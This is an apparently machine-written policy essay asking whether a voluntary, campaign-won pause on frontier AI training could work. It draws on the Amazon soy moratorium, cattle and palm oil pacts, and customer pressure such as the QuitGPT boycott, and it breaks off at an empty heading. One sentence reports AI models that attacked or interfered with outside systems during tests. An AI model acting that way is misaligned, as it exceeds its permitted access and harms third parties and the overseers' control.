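# Could a Campaign-Won Voluntary Industry Pause Work for Frontier AI?

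## What were the soy and palm oil pacts, and what would an AI pause be?

A voluntary industry pause on frontier AI would be an agreement among the companies that train the most capable AI models to stop building more capable ones for a time, without a law requiring it. No such agreement existed as of December 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had each halted some training on their own that year. Farming offers a precedent. In 2006, after a campaign by the environmental group Greenpeace, the companies that bought most of the soy from the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. From 2013, the large palm oil traders made similar promises. Whether campaigners could win a comparable agreement from AI companies depends partly on how those pacts worked and partly on what the campaigners would ask for.

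### The soy pact

By the mid-2000s, deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had reached record levels, and soy was one of the causes. Most of the crop went to Europe as animal feed, so the people who ate the meat rarely knew soy was involved. Greenpeace's *Eating Up the Amazon* made the link public in April 2006. It blamed three American trading companies, Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), for buying soy from cleared forest and financing the farmers who grew it, and European food brands for ignoring this. A Greenpeace press release traced the soy to McDonald's through Sun Valley, Cargill's poultry business, which it said produced half of the chicken products McDonald's used in Europe.

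By volume McDonald's was an odd target. Its supply chain took less than 0.5 percent of the soy that buyers purchased from Brazil, according to McFall, Rodehau and Wofford (2017), in *The Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Greenpeace picked it for its brand, expecting that McDonald's would lean on Cargill and that other companies would follow. Activists in chicken costumes turned up at its restaurants, and within hours, as Rausch and Gibbs (2022), in *Brazil's Beef and Soy Moratoria on Deforestation*, tell it, the company agreed to take Amazon soy out of its European Chicken McNuggets. (The speed is a little flattering. Greenpeace had first put the question to McDonald's three months earlier.)

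Cargill held out longer. In May 2006 it disputed soy's share of the damage and promised only that its suppliers would obey the Forest Code, the Brazilian law that limits clearing on private land. Greenpeace stepped up its protests, including at Cargill's port in Santarém on the Amazon River. McDonald's surprised the campaigners by helping to bring Cargill and others into talks. In July the two trade associations of the main buyers announced what became the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006) welcomed the deal but warned that a promise of only two years might be "no more than a token gesture". The traders kept renewing it, made it indefinite in 2016, and mostly abandoned it in early 2026.

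Under the soy pact, buyers excluded rule-breakers from the market by refusing to trade with them. Traders agreed not to source or finance soy grown on Amazon land deforested after July 2008 (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*). The cutoff was originally July 2006, but the working group of traders and environmental organisations that ran the pact later moved it to match a 2012 revision of the Forest Code.

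Suppose a rancher clears a stretch of forest in 2010. Typically the rancher would graze cattle there until the soil was exhausted, then sell the land to a soy farmer. Under the pact, satellite images show the clearing and, some seasons later, the soy. The working group puts the farm on a shared blacklist, and the traders who buy about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy refuse to buy its soy. A soy farmer who knows this will pay less for the land or will not buy it, so the rancher has less reason to clear it. The pact does not ban clearing itself, so a farm that cleared forest for cattle could go on selling soy from its older fields. But if the farmer planted soy on the new clearing, the traders would refuse the farm's whole soy harvest, including soy from the older fields.

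So the pressure passed from brands with reputations to lose, to traders that could refuse to buy, to farmers unknown to European shoppers. Rausch and colleagues report that direct clearing of forest for new soy fell to nearly zero.

### Palm oil

Campaigners used much the same tactics on palm oil, an ingredient in products such as chocolate and soap, which growers in Indonesia and Malaysia were planting on cleared rainforest and drained peat swamp. In March 2010 Greenpeace released a spoof advertisement in which an office worker unwraps a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Two months later Nestlé, the maker of KitKat, promised to remove deforestation from its supply chain. The campaigners then targeted the traders further up the supply chain. In December 2013 Wilmar, a Singapore company that handled more than a third of the world's palm oil trade, adopted a policy of "no deforestation,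 no peat, no exploitation", where "exploitation" referred to the treatment of workers and local communities. Cargill, Musim Mas and other large traders followed with their own policies.

Under these pledges, which the trade calls NDPE pledges, each company writes its own policy and decides which suppliers to drop. The soy traders instead shared one rule, one cutoff date and one blacklist, a difference that matters for AI.

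### How frontier AI gets built

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and software adjusts the parameters after each error. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, models learn advanced skills through trial, error and feedback, as SmarterX explains. Developers also run many smaller experiments to find better methods.

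All of it consumes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply in data centres. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Compute used for one is unavailable for the others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up but plausible breakdown in which 64 percent goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. AI models also do some of the research, so a model that is never released to customers can still speed up work on the next one.

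Few companies train models at or near the highest capability. The American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are close behind, and Chinese developers often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

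The supply chain behind them is narrow too. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent them out. The developers train models on compute they rent or buy, then sell access to the public and to enterprise customers (businesses that use the models in their own work or products). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate from *The Information* of up to $517 billion over eleven months for Anthropic's compute agreements alone.

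Unlike the soy chain, the AI supply chain has no trader in the middle. Enterprise customers resemble McDonald's, at least in buying something whose production they do not control. Developers resemble the farmers, since they do what the campaign wants stopped, but they sell much of their output directly. The closest equivalents to Cargill, a firm through which most of the trade must pass, are the chip and cloud companies, which supply developers instead of buying from them. The comparison still partly holds, because the soy traders were also lenders and the pact covered their loans. But without a trader in the middle, an AI pact could take two quite different forms. Developers could restrain themselves, which is roughly like asking soy farmers to sign, or their suppliers and customers could refuse to deal with any developer that broke a rule.

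### Four things a campaign might ask for

The mildest demand is a hold on releases, under which developers would keep new models off the market but otherwise carry on as before. Outsiders can fairly easily see whether a model is on sale. Something similar has happened, though not by choice, when export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, as Fortune (2026) reports. But a company can still use an unreleased model internally, including for AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that once a model can substantially automate AI development, controls have to cover its use as well as its training. Here, a pause means a temporary halt to training or building more capable models, while existing ones may stay on sale, so a hold on releases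 alone does not qualify.

A halt to large training runs comes closer to what most people mean by an AI pause. An open letter of March 2023 asked for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and You On AI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that no major lab complied. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar demand with a numerical threshold. It would count a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if, among other tests, its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and would allow such training only where developers can guarantee safety. A limit of this kind would suit a cutoff date, because a pact could exclude any model over the threshold that a developer trained after a given day. The limit would also have to specify which kind of training it covers. For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on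 its latest models intended for deployment, while the delay that Anthropic announced in November applied to pretraining.

Even if large training runs stopped, developers could still make models more capable by finding better algorithms and getting more from the same chips. Some proposals therefore call for a halt to all capabilities research. The draft treaty would restrict both research and training, on the grounds that limiting only one lets capabilities grow through the other. By its estimate, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold each year, so a threshold of 9,000 chips today would fall to 1,000 in two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. A halt to research is the most thorough of the demands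 and probably the hardest to police, since so much of the activity is people and software running small experiments.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Others use the word more loosely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts a temporary pause as one way to pace, along with milder options such as making developers do their AI research with models that are nine months old. Larsen and Dean, of the same group, would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a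 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up as AI improves AI, by a year. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", and this vagueness is a serious handicap for a campaign. Paulo Adario, who led Greenpeace's work on the Amazon, credited the soy victory to a demand that everyone could understand. "No training above this size after this date" is that kind of demand, but a cap on one category of compute is not.

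### Campaign-won, voluntary, industry-wide

A pact is campaign-won if people who do not run the companies organised pressure for it and the companies would not otherwise have agreed. The soy pact fairly clearly meets this definition. In May 2006 Cargill offered only to comply with the law, but in July it accepted much more. Pressure from protesters and customers had grown in between, while legal requirements had not.

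It is less clear whether campaigners won the AI pauses of summer 2026. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models attacked or interfered with outside systems during tests, but also *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Employees can certainly be campaigners, but it is harder to say that of Amodei, who also signed.

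"Voluntary" means that no law or government order compels the companies to join or stay. They may still act reluctantly, and the state may still be involved. Brazil's environment ministry, for example, formally backed the soy pact in 2008. The AI debate differs in that little of it is addressed to companies. The employees' letter, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". PauseAI wants a treaty. OpenAI, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. The 2023 letter did ask the labs directly, but they ignored it.

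An industry-wide pact needs to cover enough of the market that companies gain little by staying out. For the soy traders, about 90 percent was enough. The AI equivalent would be a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop together under shared conditions. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By that standard, the separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic look more like a pair of NDPE pledges than like the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Each company chose its own terms and restart date, and neither was bound by what the other did.

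## Why did the soy pact cut deforestation when similar pacts did less?

The soy traders' shared rule reduced deforestation measurably more than palm oil companies' separate promises or the agreements that Brazilian slaughterhouses began signing in 2009. But the same traders refused when campaigners asked them for a similar promise in the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon. Comparing these cases gives a rough list of what a campaign-won pact needs, which one can check against the AI industry.

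### How much forest the pact saved

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch, Munger and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the two years before the pact, nearly 30 percent of the new soy area in the Amazon replaced forest, and the rest replaced pasture or other open land. By 2014 the share replacing forest had fallen to about 1 percent, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime. In the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

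Soy kept expanding, so a slump in the crop cannot explain the change. But these figures do not show how much forest the pact saved. If soy farmers moved onto old pasture and ranchers then cleared forest to replace it, the soy figure could drop to 1 percent even if the pact saved no forest. The Brazilian government was also cracking down on clearing in the Amazon at the time, so the Cerrado was an imperfect comparison.

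Heilmayr, Rausch, Munger and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the pact's effect on deforestation from other causes. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the farming frontier and used satellite maps to record whether and when each point lost its forest between 2002 and 2016. They then used a method called triple differences to compare, at once, years before and after the pact, land in the Amazon and in the Cerrado, and land that suits soy and land that does not. The pact should have affected only soy-suitable land in the Amazon after 2006, while most other causes would also have affected clearing elsewhere. For example, a general crackdown in the Amazon would also slow clearing on land too poor for soy, and a fall in soy prices would also slow clearing on good soy land in the Cerrado.

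After 2006 the yearly deforestation rate on soy-suitable land in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on unsuitable land there. In the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply, the gap was 0.42 points, so something else must have caused part of the Amazon's drop. After allowing for this and for other differences between places, the researchers estimated that the pact lowered the yearly rate by 0.66 points, give or take 0.32. That means 35 percent less deforestation on soy-suitable land than there would otherwise have been, or about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over ten years. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly a fifth to a half.

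Even on this land, the pact explains only a quarter of the fall in deforestation between 2002 and 2016. Heilmayr and colleagues found no clear effect in places where the traders' working group did not monitor clearing and farmers had not entered their boundaries in the public land registry. Where there was both monitoring and registration, the deforestation rate fell by about 1.5 points. Registration without the pact had no clear effect either. So farmers seem to have been deterred only when someone could trace a clearing to their farm and buyers would act on it.

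Gibbs and colleagues found that in the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally while the pact was in force, but traders excluded only 115 for breaking the pact. The researchers suggest that farmers took the pact more seriously than the law. Perhaps they did, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pact was also easier to obey. It covered only soy fields, while the law covered the whole farm.

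### Why the cattle agreements did less

In 2009 Greenpeace published *Slaughtering the Amazon*, a report on cattle ranching. The four largest meatpackers promised not to buy from ranches that had cleared forest after October of that year. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were suing or threatening to sue ranchers, slaughterhouses and retailers, and they pressed slaughterhouses to sign settlements against buying cattle from illegally cleared land. Greenpeace was campaigning to protect the same forest as in the soy campaign, but with more legal pressure on the industry.

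The cattle agreements achieved less than the soy pact. Lyons-White, Cammelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and conducted 268 interviews and focus groups on soy, cattle, palm oil and cocoa for *Supply chain structures shape governance options and outcomes for deforestation-risk commodities*. Early research found that the cattle agreements had no effect on forests around the slaughterhouses. A later study found that the meatpackers' promise reduced deforestation for cattle by 15 percent across three states between 2010 and 2018.

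The soy traders, who together handled about 90 percent of the crop, joined their pact almost simultaneously, whereas slaughterhouses signed theirs one at a time over more than a decade. According to Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2025), five of the soy pact's members handled almost 60 percent of the crop, and only one of the fifteen most exposed traders was outside the pact in 2022. No trade association organised the slaughterhouses, and each had to check its own suppliers instead of using a common blacklist.

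Soy traders also had a stronger hold on farmers than slaughterhouses had on ranchers. As Rausch and Gibbs explain, nearly all Amazon soy goes straight from the farm to a trader. Traders often lend farmers cash, or supply seed and fertiliser on credit in return for soy at harvest, so a farmer who broke the rule could lose a buyer and a lender at once. Cattle usually pass through two or three farms before slaughter. Slaughterhouses deal directly with only about a quarter of ranchers, and check only those. A rancher can raise a calf on newly cleared land and sell it for fattening to a ranch with a clean record, and the animal can still reach a slaughterhouse that signed a pact.

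Exclusion was also less of a threat to ranchers than to soy farmers. Seven of the eight slaughterhouses that Lyons-White and colleagues interviewed could not get enough cattle to fill their capacity, so a rancher turned away by one buyer could readily find another. Soy farmers could also find buyers outside the pact, but on poor terms. One interviewee said that firms specialising in blocked soy "already knew the producer had to sell" and drove the price down. The share of the market held by participating buyers seems to have mattered for cattle too. Rausch and Gibbs cite a study in which clearing for pasture fell more where the big meatpackers had a large share of the market than it did elsewhere.

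### Why the traders refused in the Cerrado

The Cerrado is the most useful comparison, because the crop and the biggest traders were the same. In 2017 environmental groups issued the Cerrado Manifesto, which called on companies to stop the clearing there and cited the soy pact as a model. McDonald's, Tesco, Unilever and Walmart were among its supporters. But Cargill told Brazilian farmers in a June 2019 open letter that it opposed a moratorium, and it pledged $30 million for a fund to find other solutions, according to Mongabay's *Cargill rejects Cerrado soy moratorium, pledges $30 million search for ideas* (2019). More than 160 supporters of the manifesto later asked six traders to set a cutoff date of 2020. Five replied and none agreed, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Food giants seek ban on soy from deforested Brazil region*.

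The Cerrado campaign had famous brands, a handful of large traders and a working example to copy, but it still failed, partly because of the law. Landowners in the Amazon must keep 80 percent of their property as forest, while those in much of the Cerrado must keep only 20 to 35 percent as native vegetation. Almost all clearing in the Amazon was already illegal, so a promise of zero deforestation went only a little further than the law. In the Cerrado, it would have penalised farmers for clearing land they were entitled to clear. Cargill told Mongabay that it would not support a moratorium that "simply cuts off farmers for exercising their legal land rights".

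The Cerrado also mattered much more to the soy business than the Amazon did. *Regulatory politics and hybrid governance* (Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov 2024), a study based on 35 interviews with people close to the pact, puts the Amazon's share of Brazil's soy at only about 9 percent. One interviewee called the original Greenpeace campaign clever but "a bluff, because soy never ate the Amazon". Most of the crop came from other regions, above all the Cerrado, where the industry was also expanding. Cargill calculated in its *Response to Cerrado Manifesto Statement of Support (SoS)* that almost 96 percent of the Brazilian soy it bought directly was already free of recent clearing. If that is right, a moratorium would have cost Cargill little at first and more later, because most of the threatened land that suited soy was on properties that did not yet grow any.

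Traders also had more competition in the Cerrado. Glenn Hurowitz, who runs the campaign group Mighty Earth, told Mongabay that Cargill feared others would "step in and buy the soy" if it refused to. That fear was reasonable because the Cerrado has more small and local buyers than the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues report that companies with any zero-deforestation promise handled less than half of the Cerrado's soy exports.

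The campaigners then split, with Greenpeace objecting that the deal under discussion would not aim for zero deforestation. The talks moved towards paying farmers to keep their vegetation. In 2023 the two trade associations promised only to refuse soy from land that farmers had cleared without a permit, which is roughly what Cargill had first offered in the Amazon.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. Training a more capable model is legal and is the core of a frontier developer's business. In both respects, a pause would be more like a Cerrado moratorium than the Amazon one.

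### Palm oil

Four companies handled 64 percent of Indonesia's palm oil exports in 2018, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* by zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues (2022). But handling a large share of exports gives a company limited control over farms if it does not know which ones supply it. The major traders bought between 15 and 90 percent of their palm oil through intermediaries, depending on the company. For soy across South America, the range was 12 to 42 percent.

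Palm oil pacts did less partly because the fruit spoils unless a mill processes it within 48 hours. Growers therefore sell it locally, and the oil reaches the trader only after a mill has combined many harvests. Smallholders grow about a third of Indonesia's crop, and most independent ones sell to a middleman before the fruit reaches the mill.

By 2020, NDPE pledges nominally covered 70 percent of the firms, but the mills could still sell to buyers without one, including some in Indonesia. Lyons-White and colleagues cite a study covering 2019 to 2022 that found the pledges had no additional effect. Farms in the areas supplying the pledged companies cleared less forest, but so did farms elsewhere, during a period when forest loss across Indonesia fell by 69 percent.

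That result does not prove the pledges useless. If the pledges changed what the whole industry regarded as acceptable, growers outside their reach would have improved too, and a comparison between the groups would miss it. The study also began more than five years after Wilmar's pledge, too late to catch any early effect. Smallholders are not the whole problem either, since industrial plantations have taken a larger share of their new land from forest than smallholders have since 2014. Still, nobody has shown that the palm oil pledges worked, as researchers have for the soy pact.

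### How voluntary was the soy pact?

The soy pact was voluntary, but it depended heavily on the Brazilian state. The traders used the national space agency's deforestation maps to find new clearings and the public land registry to identify the owners. The Forest Code already prohibited most of what the pact penalised.

The state later joined the pact itself. When the environment ministry signed up in 2008, the space agency took over the monitoring until a private firm replaced it. Banco do Brasil, the state-controlled bank that provides much of the country's farm lending, joined in 2010. According to Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov, the bank refused credit for land on the traders' blacklist. A soy farmer who broke a private rule could therefore lose access to public money, a penalty the traders could not have imposed alone.

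The government joined two years after the companies had signed, so it did not create the pact. Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov think an earlier entry could have brought delay and bureaucracy, and they note that the late entry let the industry take credit for the result. Although the traders joined voluntarily, the pact was close to compulsory for farmers who wanted to sell to them. The farmers' association, Aprosoja, turned down an invitation to join, but its members still had to follow a rule that their buyers had negotiated with environmental groups.

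More state power would not necessarily have helped. Prosecutors could force slaughterhouses to sign the cattle agreements, while nobody could force the soy traders to sign theirs, yet the cattle agreements were less effective. But losing state support did hurt. On farms in the state of Pará, the effect of the prosecutors' settlements shrank by 89 percent after President Jair Bolsonaro's government loosened environmental rules, according to research that Lyons-White and colleagues cite.

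### Six conditions

Gibbs and colleagues credited the soy pact's success to a few buyers who controlled purchases and finance, simple requirements, transparent monitoring, government action against deforestation, and the involvement of campaigners and public agencies. Comparing it with the less successful pacts suggests a slightly different list.

Some conditions help get a pact signed. Campaigners can embarrass companies with exposed brands. If a few firms control most of the trade, a handful of signatures can cover it. Companies are more likely to sign if restraint requires little sacrifice, as it did for soy farmers with plenty of old pasture to plant on. Other conditions decide whether the pact works once it exists. Violations have to be visible to someone who will act on them. There must be few outsiders willing to deal with anyone the members exclude. The state should support the pact,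 or at least not be hostile to it.

| Condition | Amazon soy | Amazon cattle | Cerrado soy | Indonesian palm oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed brands | Yes | Some, but most beef stays in Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| Few chokepoint firms | Yes | A few large firms, over 100 small ones | Same big traders, more local rivals | At export, not at the mills |
| Visible violations | Yes | Only on the last farm | Less so than in closed forest | On plantations more than smallholdings |
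| Cheap restraint | Yes | Not for poorer ranchers | No | For large growers more than smallholders |
| Few outsiders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supportive state | Yes | Yes, until 2019 | No, much clearing is legal | Unclear |
| Result | Large reduction | Small or uncertain reduction | No pact | No proven extra effect |

### How far to trust the list

Four cases are few for testing six conditions, especially when only one was a clear success. Anything else peculiar to Amazon soy would fit the record equally well. Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov mention an economic crisis in the soy industry in the early 2000s, which left companies more vulnerable to pressure, and the Amazon's romantic appeal to foreigners, which few savannas share. Either could belong on the list. The studies are also not fully independent, since Gibbs and Rausch worked on both main effect studies and the comparison with cattle.

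The conditions also tend to occur together. Large, well-funded soy farms are easy to see from space, sell directly to traders and can afford to comply. Small farms more often lack all three advantages. This makes it hard to say which condition made the soy pact effective, or whether a pact could succeed with only four or five of them.

The evidence that visible violations matter is the strongest, because Heilmayr and colleagues could compare monitored and unmonitored places under the same pact. Variation among cattle districts gives some support to the idea that having few outsiders helps. The evidence that cheap restraint matters comes largely from the Cerrado, where several things differed at once. The role of exposed brands is the hardest to judge, because campaigners had some to target in every case. The comparison shows that exposed brands are not enough, but it cannot show that a pact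 needs them. That claim has to rest on the history of 2006, when Cargill acted after McDonald's did.

Public enforcement is the most serious rival explanation for the soy pact's success. In 2004, two years before the pact, Brazil launched a national plan against Amazon deforestation, and the government later created reserves, raised penalties and restricted credit to farmers who broke forest rules. Deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, and the decline began before the traders signed. Heilmayr and colleagues tested several of these policies separately and still found that the pact reduced deforestation. Their method would not account for any enforcement that affected soy-suitable land in the Amazon more than other Amazon land and soy land in the Cerrado.

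The traders also had help in achieving the 35 percent reduction, because the maps and the registry that made farms identifiable were public. If the Brazilian government had not built them for its own purposes, the same companies might have signed the same pact and saved very little forest.

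## Can customers push AI developers into a pause?

Greenpeace put pressure on Cargill through McDonald's, and a campaign for an AI pause would need a customer that could put similar pressure on AI developers. McDonald's was a good target partly because of its famous name. Giving up Amazon soy also cost it almost nothing, since chicken raised on other soy tastes the same. And it bought so much chicken from Cargill that Cargill had far more at stake than a small amount of soy business.

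AI's best-known brand belongs to a developer rather than a customer. ChatGPT leads its rivals on brand recall, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026), and its maker, OpenAI, does the training that a campaign would want to stop. Shaming OpenAI would put pressure on the producer, so it is more like shaming a soy farm than a restaurant. Much of the buying power belongs to businesses, few of which the public connects with AI.

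### Who pays the developers

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, about 80 percent of it from enterprise customers who pay by usage (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Consumers matter much less to the company. Emarketer, a research firm, forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

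OpenAI depends more on the public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumers and businesses each supplied about half of its $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million paid. But consumers' leverage is shrinking. Revenue from businesses doubled in three months while revenue from consumers grew by 20 percent, which means consumers must have supplied more than 60 percent of the total a quarter earlier.

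It is less clear whether either company relies on a few large buyers. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, which suggests a broad base, but the count does not show how much the largest customers spend. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If the story is true, that amount was about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for half a year.

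Business customers can also leave easily. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let the buyer cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. In theory, this gives customers a lot of leverage if enough of them want the same thing. Anthropic has been trying to reduce the risk of customers leaving by offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel.

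### The QuitGPT boycott

Consumers have already tried a boycott, though not to get a pause. QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, began as a protest about money in politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million each to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and a group that campaigns against AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thought ChatGPT was an ideal target because it was so easy to leave. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes this line: "It takes ten seconds to switch to an alternative."

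A dispute over military contracts then made the boycott much bigger. In late February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to end a $200 million contract with Anthropic unless the company allowed unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic refused, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of opening the way to mass surveillance and "killer robots". QuitGPT objected to what the military might do with AI, but did not ask OpenAI to stop training models.

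On 28 February, the day after the announcement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent, compared with a usual daily change of about 9 percent, according to the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that one-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that Claude's US downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, while ChatGPT's fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday. By Monday, Claude was the most popular phone app in the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

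These percentages do not reveal how many people left. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants by early March, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so roughly one user in 600 had joined. Even 2.5 million would have been less than 0.3 percent. The count was also generous, because it included people who had only shared a boycott message on social media. In June, Everything-PR gave the number who had pledged to cancel as 700,000. Most users pay nothing anyway. If the 1.5 million paid at the rate that ChatGPT's users did later in the year, about 130,000 of them were subscribers. (Boycotters may well have been keener users than average, so the real number could be higher.)

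OpenAI kept the contract but made a concession. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of American citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The timing suggests that the backlash mattered, although we can't separate the effect of deleted apps from that of bad publicity. OpenAI also gave up little. Altman pointed to constitutional and legal limits on surveillance that already existed, much as Cargill first offered only to make its suppliers obey the Forest Code.

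A lasting effect is harder to find. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier and 132 percent higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by techyes. But ChatGPT also had 78 percent more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up only about 30 percent that month.

ChatGPT was already losing ground before the Pentagon deal. Its share of daily users among the main chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, with most of the gain going to Google's Gemini, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). By April the share was 38 percent, so the decline did not obviously speed up after the boycott. Claude's share rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, according to a later Apptopia update. In March, Apptopia had attributed Claude's early surge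 mainly to a better product and a push to get people to install the app. But most of the rise came after that, and the publicity from the Pentagon dispute probably helped.

OpenAI's revenue grew by 17 percent in the second quarter, just after the boycott, and by almost 50 percent in the third. The boycott could have contributed to the slower growth in the second quarter. *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (Makwana, 2026) mentions a drop in paid subscriptions by July. But OpenAI then added about 22 million paying users in three months, so any damage was either small or short-lived.

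A boycott might hurt an AI developer more by worrying investors than by reducing subscriptions. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, so it needs investors to keep believing it will grow. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still active in June, as the company considered a share listing. Concern about investors might lead OpenAI to respond even to a small boycott. It would hardly make a pause attractive, though, because investors in a company with such large losses are paying for future growth.

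### Where the boycotters went

QuitGPT's main weakness as a model for a pause campaign is that it sent customers to other frontier developers. It recommended Claude and Gemini, along with some smaller services that it considered more private. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, about 60% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models. People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest were therefore helping to pay for the development of new frontier models.

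Greenpeace did not have this problem with soy because it objected to all soy from newly cleared forest, whoever traded it, so McDonald's could not have satisfied the campaign by switching from Cargill to Bunge.

The way consumers buy AI further weakens their ability to push developers into a pause. Four researchers, led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School, studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 2.9 percent of consumers in the study's main sample paid for at least one of the services in April 2026, and that the companies kept only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers for a year. Switching rose when a company released a major new model. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) adds that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes.

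Bregman was therefore right that these customers are easily persuaded to switch. But they also tend to switch when someone releases a better model, which rewards the work a pause would stop. Losing another hundred thousand subscribers may also make little difference to a company that already loses more than half of them every year. The study leaves out free users and business accounts, so it cannot show whether business customers switch as readily as consumers.

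Boycotting one developer at a time still has some merit. If customers reliably favoured whichever developer accepted the strictest limits, developers would have a reason to compete on restraint, and Claude did gain users when Anthropic turned the Pentagon down. But Claude was about as good as ChatGPT, so those users didn't have to accept a worse model. To reward a developer that paused alone, customers would have to stay with it while its rivals released better models.

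### Boycotting all of it

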